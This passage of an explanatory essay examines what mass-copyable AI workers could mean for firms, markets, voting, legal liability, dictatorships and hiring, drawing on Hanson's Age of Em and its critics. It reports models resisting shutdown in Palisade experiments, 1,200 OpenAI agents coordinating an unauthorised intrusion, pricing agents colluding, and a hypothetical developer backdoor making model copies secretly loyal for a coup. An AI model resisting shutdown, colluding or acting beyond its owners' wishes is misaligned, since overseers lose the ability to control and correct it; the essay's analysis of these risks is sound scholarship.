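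Patel thinks AI managers would know almost everything about the business, while shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". If so, the principal–agent problem would disappear within the firm but get worse between the firm and its owners.

Patel also expects intellectual property to become the main difference between firms. General Motors could hire engineers as good as Tesla's, but couldn't legally take Tesla's self-driving model or the driving records behind it. Chatterji and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that AI becomes so good at uncovering competitors' secrets that firms can't keep any. Competition might then eliminate most of the profit from new ideas. One person might build a large company with AI workers, but others could soon copy its structure.

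Chatterji and colleagues don't predict whether old or new firms would gain more. New firms have no established procedures to change, while large firms may have better access to chips and closer relationships with AI developers. They also assume that AI falls short of an all-knowing planner that might make firms and markets unnecessary.

### How coordination limits size

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that the obstacles to unlimited growth of firms seem to come from human nature. People communicate slowly and mostly dislike work, but AI agents could share information almost instantly, and developers could try to train them not to shirk. A firm could also use data from one copy of an agent to improve all the others, and apply the same skills in many industries. The paper cites a model in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden change from many specialised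 firms to a few large ones.

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, distinguish between how skilled agents are and how well they coordinate. In their worked example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1 + m)^(y−1),

where L is the workers' skill and y is their ability to coordinate. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When y is below 1, the final term is the growing burden of dealing with more colleagues. Output per worker is highest when the firm has

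1.75/(1 − y) − 1

workers. Skill doesn't appear in this formula, so more skilled copies would produce more without making it worthwhile to have a bigger firm.

When the coordination level, y, is 0.78, the average for people in the example, the best firm size is seven. At 0.99 it is 174. A firm of a million copies, as in the running example, would be the best size only if y were about 0.999998. If y were 0.78, each copy in that firm would produce about a tenth as much as it would in a firm of seven. Once y passes 1, a bigger firm is always more productive, and a single giant AI firm takes over any market large enough to absorb its output, though smaller markets can still support human firms.

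Imas and colleagues call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and their results scenarios, not forecasts. The firm sizes aren't realistic, since some human companies employ hundreds of thousands of people. But the results are still useful for showing that slow improvement in coordination could have little effect on firms for years and then a very large one.

Current systems seem to be well below that threshold. *From Grind to Grasp* reports estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's results on a benchmark called SEC-Bench Pro. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If the sixteen share the work equally and run in parallel, they finish in about a quarter of the time at about four times the cost. A company might pay that to fix an urgent fault, but not to process its invoices.

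### Cheaper markets and smaller firms

AI agents could also make it easier for firms to buy from outsiders. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, though the agents could also clog markets with requests and make prices harder to compare.

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) predict that large companies will break up in fields where knowledge changes quickly. A hundred suppliers with a custom connection between every pair have 4,950 connections to maintain, but they need only 100 if they all use one standard. A small company could then do each job by combining specialised agents that belong to other firms.

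Klein and Wieczorek say the prediction holds only if the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. If ten suppliers each write one part of a report, checking each part may be easy, but 45 pairs of parts could contradict each other. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, also acknowledge that the work could return to large firms if the owner of the standard becomes a gatekeeper or legal liability becomes concentrated.

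Liability is another support for firms that the procedure is meant to find. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that an organisation may have to answer for an AI's output, which is a separate matter from who can produce it most cheaply. A client who buys an audit assembled from the work of 20 agents will probably still want a single company to be liable for it. Governments can also favour firms. Coase noted that a sales tax applies when one firm buys from another, but not when a single firm does both jobs.

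The effect on firm size will therefore probably differ between industries. Large firms have the advantage where work depends on private data and a lot of shared context, while small firms have a better chance where work is standardised and easy to check, such as translating product descriptions.

### Prices when competitors use the same model

A market with many firms may not be very competitive if they all use copies of one model. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, as well as evidence from German petrol stations. Cartels are normally hard to maintain because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others. Software agents that can read each other's code could use it to decide whether to cooperate, which human managers can't do.

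AI shoppers could push prices down by comparing every seller, but they might also make the same mistakes at the same time. Hadfield and Koh note that trading algorithms probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They add that if many firms use copies of the same AI, errors could become more correlated across the economy.

### One copy under three sets of rules

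We don't know how large firms would become or what would count as a firm. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated 16 AI providers that planned routes for eight customers. They made an exact copy of each provider's planning skill and had the group complete 64 tasks with only four compute slots. They ran the simulation under three sets of rules.

| | Copy as new supplier | Copy as licensed skill | Copy as successor |
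|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the copied skill | The copy | The original provider | The copy |
| Who owes the work | The copy | A temporary worker with no account | The original and its copy, jointly |
| Who gets paid | The copy | The original provider | Whichever of them does the task |
| Economic participants at the end | 40 | 24, plus 64 temporary workers | 40 |

The routes, completion times and results were identical in all three runs. The first and third sets of rules produced the same number of participants, but with different duties. The simulation shows that the same technology can do the same work under very different economic arrangements. It doesn't show which rules work best. Every task succeeded, so nobody had to take over another's failed job, and Gurney and Morstatter say that their results have no bearing on efficiency, incentives or realism.

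Suppose one of the million copies bungles an audit. Under the first set of rules, the client has a claim against the copy, whose account may be empty. Under the second, the duty belonged to a temporary worker that no longer exists, so the client needs another rule making the company responsible. Under the third, another copy from the same lineage owes the client a proper audit.

The rules also affect how competitive the market appears. A million copies add a million sellers if each is a separate supplier, but only one if a single company licenses them all. A regulator who only counted sellers would think the market was far more competitive in the first case, even if the copies charged the same prices in both.

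In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) said that people trade rights, not physical things, and that the law largely determines what those rights are. If bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the arrangement that produced the most wealth, whoever held the rights at first. Cheap AI negotiators could bring some markets closer to that outcome. But people who hold valuable rights can charge others for them, so the rules that first assign those rights would still affect who gets rich from AI copies.

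## Work out the effects on politics, law and rights

Elections, courts and governments also depend on the fact that nobody can copy a person. A party cannot quickly create a million adult voters. Someone who signs a contract is still one person when payment is due. Rulers need thousands of people to carry out their orders, and every ruler eventually dies. Copying could weaken each of these limits, but as with firms, an institution may not depend on them alone.

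Some of the resulting problems arise only if AI systems have rights, or *moral status*, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, while others would arise even if no AI ever felt anything.

| Rule or practice | What it takes for granted | Does the problem depend on AI rights or moral status? |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | Nobody can mass-produce voters | Yes, copies must be able to vote |
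| People answer for their contracts and debts | A person stays one person | No |
| Rulers need cooperation | Each soldier or official can refuse | No |
| Regimes eventually change | Leaders and officials age and die | No, though the harm to the copies themselves does |
| A rejected applicant can try elsewhere | Institutions judge differently | No |

### Copyable voters

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that if a country gave the vote to digital minds with as good a moral claim to it as people have, those minds could soon form an enormous majority. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to control the government, including taxes, benefits and property law.

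In an election with 50 million voters, the million copies in the running example could overturn any lead of less than two percentage points. If the law gave a vote to any copy that existed on election day, the same chips could run each copy for one minute and then replace it, producing 1.44 billion voters in a day, more than any country has now. A minimum period of residence would prevent this, but it would not stop an owner who could afford to keep the copies running.

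A universal basic income would have a similar problem if digital minds had an equal claim to it. If their number kept growing, equal payments would fall below what a human needs to live on. Paying according to need wouldn't help humans either, because the money that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

Shulman and Bostrom look for remedies by asking what we would do if humans could copy themselves. They expect we would change constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, people who copied themselves might have to share their one vote with their copies. Would-be parents might need a permit, or have to deposit enough money to cover their offspring's needs. If such rules would be fair to those humans, they may also be fair to digital minds.

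Vote-sharing makes sense for a copy made yesterday, which will probably vote as its original does, but less sense after twenty years, when the copy may have its own friends, work and opinions but still only a millionth of a vote. An owner could also get around the rule by training a million slightly different minds that all support the same party, instead of copying one. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue more broadly that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They tentatively suggest that copies made illegally might have less political power, which would remove a reason for making them. But it would also penalise the copies for something their makers did.

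Another option is to design digital minds that want to protect human rights and property. Shulman and Bostrom think this could be a defensible compromise, but they worry that designing a mind's preferences may be wrong for the same reason that many people would object to genetically engineering children to support the existing order.

All of this assumes that copies can vote. Even if they can't, their owner could have them write to every legislator or answer every public consultation under different names. Bostrom and Shulman expect that laws that assume groups are hard to coordinate, such as campaign finance laws, may need revision.

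### Who answers for a copy

When an AI agent splits into copies, someone has to decide which of them holds its contracts, debts and permissions. Gurney and Morstatter showed that the rules could assign a copy's duties in several ways without changing the work it does. But a court also has to find out which AI took each action.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult AIs from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the new set-up has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

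Arbel and colleagues say that the law needs two kinds of identification. *Thin identity* connects each AI action to a human who may have to answer for it. They argue, against some legal scholars, that this isn't enough, because the human may be bankrupt, abroad or dead, or may have taken reasonable care and still not have foreseen what the AI would do. They also want *thick identity*, which groups AIs by their goals so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. They stress that this doesn't require AIs to be conscious, because a fine can influence any system that pursues goals and needs money to achieve them.

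To explain the difficulty, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give her own money to Betty before a court can take it. Similarly, deleting one of a million AI copies that share a goal may deter none of them.

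A little evidence suggests that some models distinguish between themselves and their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told they were the only copy. OpenAI's o3 resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". But small changes in wording can affect a model's behaviour for many reasons, so these results don't show what a model would treat as a punishment.

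As a solution, Arbel and colleagues propose the *A-corp*, a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The AI manager could give subordinate AIs limited permission to use that certificate. Because AIs need money and compute to achieve anything, they expect managers to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that shared control with AIs that had other goals would lose their resources and close. The survivors would behave like single agents, and courts would not have to decide what makes two copies the same AI.

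This would work well for the bungled audit in the previous section. The client would sue the A-corp that signed the audit, and it wouldn't matter how many copies had worked on it or whether they still existed. It would work less well for the internet connection, because an AI that breaks into a network has no reason to show a certificate. An owner could also set up a thousand A-corps with almost no money and let them go bankrupt when they lose in court, unless the law required insurance or minimum capital. Competition also takes time to eliminate badly run companies, which could do a lot of harm first. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whom they cite, would instead ban algorithms from running businesses, arguing that criminals would benefit most.

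Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose that when an agent splits, its copies should divide its remaining authority between them. Otherwise, an agent with permission to spend $10,000 could make a million copies and spend $10 billion. For debts, however, it would be safer to make all the copies, or the company that owns them, liable for the whole amount. If each copy owed only a share, or new copies owed nothing, an agent could escape its creditors by moving its business to a copy.

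Bostrom and Shulman compare closely related copies to the same person at different times. We hold people responsible for what they did last year, and such copies might share responsibility for each other's actions. They add that threats of individual punishment won't work on minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group, so the law might have to penalise the group's aims or its creators.

### Rulers who need fewer people

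A ruler needs soldiers and officials to collect taxes or put down a revolt, and each of them can refuse. If 100 officers each have an independent 5% chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that at least one refuses is 99.4%. If the officers are instead 100 copies of an AI system that has the same 5% chance of refusing, and the copies always decide alike, the chance is 5%.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) makes an early version of this argument about brain emulations. A government could test one emulation thoroughly, including in staged situations that reveal its loyalties, and save it. It could then make billions of copies to staff its army, police and civil service, possibly enough to watch every resident. After a short period of work, the government would replace each copy with a fresh one from the saved state, so that none had time to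 change its mind. Shulman notes that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

The argument requires only AI that can do officials' work and reliably follows one person's orders, whether or not it is an emulation or has feelings or rights. In one respect, current language models already fit Shulman's description, because every new conversation starts from the same frozen weights. Bostrom and Shulman expect despots with such technology to have less need to accommodate the elite or the public. They add that international peace could suffer if governments no longer had to worry about revolts against their wars.

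A developer might not need the government's consent to stage a coup. If the developer hid a backdoor that made a model obey it, every ministry that used copies of the model would have AI officials secretly loyal to the developer. A conspirator would normally have to recruit human officials one at a time.

**Loyalty is hard to guarantee.** In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, Hanson argues that sharing values has always been easier within a small team than across a nation. Parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, and their values may change as they do. Finding and correcting these changes could take considerable resources. A ruler could avoid the problem by constantly resetting copies that serve as officials, but they would then lose what they had learned. Hanson also doubts that shared values are enough for good coordination. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that organised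 an unauthorised intrusion show that copies can coordinate against their owner's wishes.

**Copies need hardware.** The million copies in the running example could read messages, assess taxes and write propaganda, but they couldn't arrest anyone without robots or human police. Assigning one copy to watch each resident of a country of 50 million full time would take 170,000 to 6.8 million chips at the speeds in Epoch AI's estimate, depending on how much text each copy had to keep in context. The upper figure is twice the number of GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025. A government would need fewer chips if it watched only some people, or watched everyone only some of the time. Technicians and chip suppliers could refuse to provide or run the hardware, but there are far fewer of them than there are soldiers and officials.

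**Rivals would have copies too.** Someone who tries to seize power may face a parliament, companies and other countries with AI systems of their own. Public weights help the opposition, but a downloaded model is not much use without chips to run it, so this check on power depends on how widely control of data centres is shared. Rivalry between countries could also make the problem worse. Shulman argues that if self-sacrificing copies made an economy grow much faster, a country that banned them might drop its ban to keep up with one that didn't.

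**Law can require shared control.** Bostrom and Shulman recommend that nobody build AI security or military forces without joint supervision by several groups in society. Shulman describes how rival states could jointly inspect compliance with a treaty. Each would contribute AI copies to an inspection team that could send only short, public messages. Regularly resetting the copies would stop them from taking military secrets home. Bostrom and Shulman warn that such arrangements fail if one side can hide a software flaw from the other.

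Because copies tend to act alike, they can also protect against a coup. If a model reliably refuses illegal orders, all of its copies will refuse, which no human army can guarantee. This protection lasts only as long as nobody can retrain or replace the model. Before copies take over from officials, governments would therefore need to decide who may change the model and who checks the changes, because afterwards there might be nobody left to enforce those rules.

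### Could a regime become permanent?

Even a secure dictator eventually dies, and succession often brings change. Karnofsky argues that digital people could remove this limit. They wouldn't have to age or die, and their surroundings wouldn't have to wear out. Whoever controlled their virtual environment could also program it to prevent or undo unwanted changes. Such a society might stay the same for as long as its computers kept running. That could keep a tyranny in place indefinitely, but Karnofsky notes that people could use the same methods to stop any dictator from gaining power.

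Karnofsky assumes that digital people are conscious and have human rights, which matters for how bad a permanent tyranny would be for them. But the argument that a tyranny could last doesn't depend on that assumption. Bostrom and Shulman imagine exact copies of an AI enforcing a constitution, minority rights or a tyrant's rule indefinitely, and an AI without feelings could do that too.

"Permanent" is a very strong claim, though. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year, and so lasts 50 years on average. If copies removed three quarters of that risk by ending mutinies and succession crises, the regime would last 200 years on average. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need a total yearly risk of about 0.007%, which means removing more than 99% of the original risk. That total would have to include foreign attack, hardware failure, mistakes in the enforcement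 software and disputes between the people who control it. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that even if copies made regimes more stable, it wouldn't follow that any regime would last forever.

Hanson's objections also apply here. A regime that keeps resetting its officials may adapt poorly and could lose to a rival that lets its officials learn, though a regime that controlled the whole world would have no such rival. Faster minds could also make politics less stable. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions kept their historical frequency but happened on digital timescales, a human would live through an implausible number of them. For example, a society that ran 50 times as fast and had one revolution per century of its own time would have one every two calendar years. They conclude that people would need extremely stable institutions to be safe, which makes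 lasting rules attractive as well as dangerous. They advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the desire to reverse them.

Humans could also be permanently disempowered without a dictator, if they gradually handed important decisions to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone doesn't prove this outcome, because people may still be able to replace the systems and take decisions back. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why every realistic way of regaining control would fail.

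### One model, many rejections

A related harm is possible with existing technology. A job applicant rejected by one employer can usually hope that another will judge them differently, but they have less reason to hope if both employers use the same software.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that recommends some applicants based on their results in online games. Employers were unlikely to consider the rest. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten.

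On average, the software rejected 41.8% of applications. If each decision were independent and had that chance of rejection, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected for all of them, as would 0.016% of those who applied for ten. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for those differences and still found more people with no recommendations than chance would produce.

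Most of these applicants faced different models from the same company, which reused their game results for up to 330 days. Some models served several employers, but few people applied to two employers that shared one. Employers that all ran copies of one model on the same information would agree even more often.

Some of the agreement may reflect real differences between applicants, which independent recruiters would notice too. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. But the experimenters had made the applicants about equally attractive, so there were no weak candidates for everyone to reject. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection came from sharing a supplier.

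Bommasani and colleagues also had 495 pymetrics models score 939 real applicants. At least 52 of the models recommended each applicant, but people don't apply for every job. When the simulation limited applicants to positions linked to the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the decisions had been independent.

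Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared model doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If three people compete for two jobs, one will miss out whether the employers share a ranking or use their own. If they share one, the second employer hires the runner-up. Sharing a model therefore affects who misses out but not how many people do.

They are right about the total, but the same people may miss out again and again. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs every year. If all the employers use one ranking that never changes, the same ten people will be out of work every year. If the employers' rankings are random and change each year, each person has a one in 100,000 chance of missing out five years in a row. The argument from a fixed number of jobs applies less well to loans. A bank can lend to everyone who qualifies, so a shared mistake could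 reduce the total number of people who get credit.

Hedden and Raghavan think that a shared model might make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one ranking to examine. The pymetrics data show that regulators would still have to check each position separately. US guidelines call for scrutiny when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. No racial group fell below that level across all positions together, but when Bommasani and colleagues looked at positions separately, they found that Black applicants did in 10.6% of them.

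Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared model loses the benefit of different judgments. Employers could regain some of that benefit by combining many models into one, though it is unclear how practical this would be. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the hiring study, has proposed that each firm add some randomness to its choices. This would give people whom the shared model ranks low a chance with some employers, though it wouldn't create any jobs.

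## Write a detailed scenario and judge it

People who argue for a lower bound say as little about the future as they can. The main alternative is to pick one technology, assume that it works, and use existing theory to describe the resulting society in detail. Hanson (2016) did this for brain emulations, or "ems", in *The Age of Em*, which covers wages, cities, law, war, marriage and swearing. His premise is close to the running example, since an employer could train one em to do a job and then copy it a million times.

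### The starting assumptions

To make an em, engineers would scan one person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then run a model of them on a computer. They would need to know how each type of cell responds to signals, but not how the cells together produce a mind. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares this to running old software on a new computer without understanding how the software works.

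He then makes some simplifying assumptions. An owner can copy an em, pause it, erase it or change its speed, at a cost roughly proportional to speed, but can make only a few small tweaks to its mind. Markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He also assumes that people have had time to get used to ems, because behaviour during a transition is harder to predict. Ems arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability, so there is plenty of work for them.

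Hanson chooses some assumptions because they make a scenario easier to analyse, rather than because they are likely. He recommends starting from such a scenario in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Simple Scenarios*. For example, a forecaster might assume a century without major wars, even if a major war is likely, because that makes it easier to work out what a particular war would change.

The book's assumption that other AI would progress slowly has held up worst. Hanson asked researchers how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, the whole journey would take two to four centuries. Language models have since advanced far faster, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The book is now most useful as an example of the method and for its conclusions that apply to any worker that can be copied.

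### From copying to clans

Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work. An em has a human mind, so it needs breaks and sleep, and its hardware still costs money while it rests. An em that works 12 hours a day costs twice as much per hour of work as one that never rests, and one that works eight hours costs three times as much. An employer can avoid paying for rest by copying a rested em at the start of the day, then ending the copy or retiring it at a very slow speed when the work is done. Under the wage rule described earlier, competition pushes pay close to the cost of hardware, so few employers could ignore such a large saving.

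Hanson's talk describes an em plumber who is copied a thousand times each day. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. The plumber remembers 20 years of two-hour working days, but the copies spent about 99% of their combined running time working.

Ems also have to be willing to live like this. Hanson compares a spur to a party guest who has taken a drug and won't remember the evening. The guest could think "I'm about to die" or "I won't remember this tomorrow". He expects most ems to take the second view, because those who do will get more work and so be copied more. He doesn't claim that this view is philosophically correct.

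The argument is weakest where a worker needs to learn, because a spur's experience is lost when the spur ends. That loss matters a lot if the spur was getting to know a complicated legal case, though it doesn't matter if the spur was standing in a queue.

A spur's colleagues may remember conversations that the original em never had. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams, whose members work together and end or retire together. He expects this mostly in large labour markets, where employers want many workers of the same kind, and less in specialised ones. Copying teams wouldn't solve the problem for customers, who would still remember what the last team promised.

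An employer that can copy anyone will hire copies of the best person for the job, so Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people. A population of a trillion ems would then include roughly a billion copies of each. He calls each group of copies a *clan*. Its members share a personality and all their memories up to the point where they split, and younger copies can see how older ones fared in the same job. Hanson therefore expects them to trust each other more than families or identical twins do. Clans would handle much of the lending, shared liability and political bargaining, since these all depend on trust.

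That last step is less secure, because people don't always organise society around those they trust most. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson himself points out that modern economies often give up closer cooperation to gain flexibility and specialisation. He also expects favouritism to be a bigger problem within clans than it is within families now, so ems would need strong rules against it, which would limit what clans could do.

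### Why go into so much detail?

Hanson says that many technologists try to predict which inventions will arrive, but few try to work out their social effects, partly because they don't believe social science contains real knowledge. He thinks it does. For example, an economist can apply supply and demand to a market that doesn't exist yet. Ems make this easier because they are psychologically human, so research on human fatigue, careers and trust should apply to them.

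The last chapter of *The Age of Em*, *Finale*, responds to common criticisms. One is that nobody can predict the behaviour of beings smarter than themselves. Hanson replies that if that were true, social scientists would be worse at predicting smart people than others, which he doesn't believe. This is a reasonable answer for ems, who would be like very able humans, but a weaker one for minds that differ from ours in other ways.

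Specific numbers can also expose mistakes that a vague description would hide. Ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals travel between them faster than they can react. At human speed, they could be anywhere on Earth. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson thinks would be typical, they would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other, and at a million times, within about 15 metres. Without these figures, someone might imagine a worldwide team of minds thinking a million times faster than ours and not notice that its members were too far apart to meet comfortably. These signal delays are one reason Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities.

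Critics can also use a scenario's numbers to test it. Hanson hopes that humans could live as wealthy retirees, partly because ems would rely on the same legal and financial systems. His colleague and fellow economist Bryan Caplan replies in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that one human year would be a thousand years or more for fast ems. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a hundred generations would be about 40%. Hanson answered in an exchange on Econlib that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan's calculation treats each generation's risk as independent, but it is a serious objection. He could make it only because Hanson had specified how fast ems would run.

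### Do the conclusions follow?

Caplan accepts emulation for the sake of argument, but thinks Hanson reasons loosely from it. He asks why employers who copy only a few people wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics with almost no personal life. He also expects owners to enslave ems and motivate them with threats, as Stalin did with his nuclear scientists.

Hanson replies that slavery has been uncommon in history and that threats of pain work badly for creative jobs. He adds that owning a worker saves little if free workers earn barely more than their hardware costs. Since the first scans would probably destroy the brain, he argues, the first ems would have to be volunteers who expected decent treatment. Caplan objects that research on motivation mostly covers workers who can quit. The dispute depends on whom employers would copy and what the law would allow, and standard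 economic theory doesn't settle either question.

Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan judged them about 80% wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted objections to only 63% of the claims, and half of those objections came from Caplan's assumption that ems would be like robots. Without that assumption, Caplan's objections would cover about a third of the claims. Five pages are a small sample, and the two men counted differently, but the exercise shows how many claims can depend on one premise. For instance, Caplan saw no reason for docile ems to form clans, but he agreed that copying productive teams would help good firms displace bad ones.

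They also disagree about growth. Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. One of his two main reasons is that factories can already produce machines equivalent to their own in one to three months. The other is that the economy's doubling time fell from about 250,000 years among foragers to 1,000 years among farmers and 15 years in the industrial era. Another speedup of similar size, 67- to 250-fold, would bring it down to between three weeks and three months.

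Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate, because zoning, scarce resources and any essential tasks they did badly would limit growth. Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming or industry. But two earlier jumps in growth are very little evidence for a precise figure, and the time a factory takes to copy its machines doesn't include the time needed to get land and permits. It is easier to defend the claim that growth would speed up if factories could make workers as well as machines.

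Scott Alexander raises a different problem in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Hanson allows small tweaks to em minds. Researchers could test tweaks on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong, so they might quickly learn to make much larger changes. Employers could then give workers the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, or control their feelings of reward. The objection is strong because it starts from Hanson's own premises. The ability to copy human minds could soon make them less human, so theories about human behaviour would become a worse guide to how they behave.

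### Too specific, or simply wrong?

Karnofsky says in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that *The Age of Em* inspired much of his essay, but he finds it "overly specific" in many places. He doesn't expect a real world of digital people to be much like the one Hanson describes. Alexander also finds the level of detail odd, and mentions two pages on how people in the far future might swear.

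Hanson's general answer to critics, in *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias, is that they should score his hundreds of forecasts one by one on whether each fits standard theory if the premises are true, then compare his average with what other social scientists would achieve. This would fairly test how well Hanson applies theory, but a government deciding whether to prepare for ems would also need to know whether the premises are true.

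The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that they are. Hanson quotes him in *Tyler Says Never Ems* as saying that the neuroscientists he knows have never mentioned such a future, and that the prices of 100-year bonds show no sign of it. Hanson replies that a typical telephone expert in 1960 wouldn't have mentioned mobile phones either, though some people had foreseen them. He thinks nearly all neuroscientists, if asked directly, would say that computer models of brain cells will eventually exist. He adds that if the future deserves a hundred books, a scenario with a 1% chance deserves one of them. That argument justifies writing the book, but it isn't a reason to expect the scenario to happen.

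Hanson has become much more confident in his analysis. A later post on Overcoming Bias quotes the book's estimate that the analysis would be useful in at least 30% of futures if his key assumptions held, and in at least 5% overall. He then raises the overall figure to 80%, mainly because he expects other AI to improve gradually and leave many jobs for ems. But the bet he proposes starts only once ems are as cheap as a typical human worker, so it doesn't address Cowen's doubt that this will ever happen. Rapid progress in language models also makes it less likely that many jobs would be left for ems.

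### How much does detail cost?

If a scenario contains 20 independent claims that are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 200 such claims, it is less than one in a billion. Readers may not notice this, because each detail looks plausible on its own. *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar warning about its own story of human extinction.

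But it would be unfair to reject *The Age of Em* because of the 12% figure, which matters only to someone who needs every claim to be true. Hanson offers the book as a set of claims that readers can judge separately. On average, 18 of the 20 claims would be true, and the chance that at least 16 are true is about 96%, so the scenario can still be useful even if a few claims are wrong.

The calculation is different when claims share a premise. Suppose all 20 claims are true if one premise holds and false if it doesn't, and the premise is 90% likely. Each claim is still 90% likely, but now there is a 90% chance they are all true and a 10% chance they are all false. A reader who wants to rely on many parts of a scenario should therefore worry most about the premises those parts share.

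Probabilities also multiply within a single chain of reasoning. If the argument for the prediction about clans has five steps, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is 59%. The prediction could still come true for some other reason.

Some scenarios instead illustrate one of many routes to the same outcome. *Why did you pick this setup?*, from the same supplement, argues that it is easy to find implausible details in any one such story, even if every route leads to the same place. That is true, but the story then provides little evidence for the outcome, so the case for it has to come from elsewhere. According to the supplement, it comes from the arguments in the first part of the book.

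### What carries over to language models

Hanson lists some things that should be true of any robot whose mind is a computer file. People can copy it, send it around the world at the speed of light, and keep it running for as long as they maintain the hardware. Neither these points nor his wage rule depends on the mind being human, so they also apply to a million copies of a language model.

| Prediction about ems | What it depends on | Does it apply to language models? |
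|---|---|---|
| Employers train a few and copy many | Copying costs less than training | Yes, developers already do this |
| A few originals supply most workers | Employers can copy the best | Yes, a few models already dominate |
| Most workers are short-lived copies | Human minds need rest | Yes, but for a different reason |
| Employers copy whole teams | Team members need the same memories | Partly, since records can replace some memories |
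| Clans handle finance and liability | Copies trust and care about each other | Doubtful |
| Workers marry, retire and follow religions | Ems keep human desires | No |

Language models don't get tired, but long conversations use much more chip capacity than short ones, so a company has a good reason to start fresh copies often. Ending a copy may also waste less than ending an em, because the company can save the copy's records and use them to train the others, while nobody in Hanson's scenario can merge what two ems have learned.

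The same records reduce the need to copy a whole team. A new copy can read what its predecessor agreed with a colleague, although it may miss something that nobody wrote down. Copying the full team would be more useful when its members share a lot of context that would be slow to reread.

Clans are the most doubtful case. The million copies would share weights but not a childhood or jointly owned property, and they might not care what happened to each other. Two rival companies could use the same model to negotiate against each other. Ownership and the law would probably matter more than shared weights in deciding which copies count as one borrower or defendant.

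In an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says that programs and ems differ in their desires because programmers can write goals directly into a program, while ems inherit theirs from human evolution. Language models fit neither description, because developers shape their behaviour through training without full control over the result, and much of the training text describes what people want. We therefore can't assume that a model would want leisure or a family, or that it would have no goals except its owner's.

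Caplan may be a better guide than Hanson here, because AI developers can try to train docile workers. Hanson was considering employers who would have to find docile people to copy, and he had good reasons to doubt that they could find enough or would want to. If the training succeeds, many of Hanson's predictions about how workers would organise themselves won't apply, but if it fails, the models' goals may be unlike those of the ems either man described.

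### A checklist for judging scenarios

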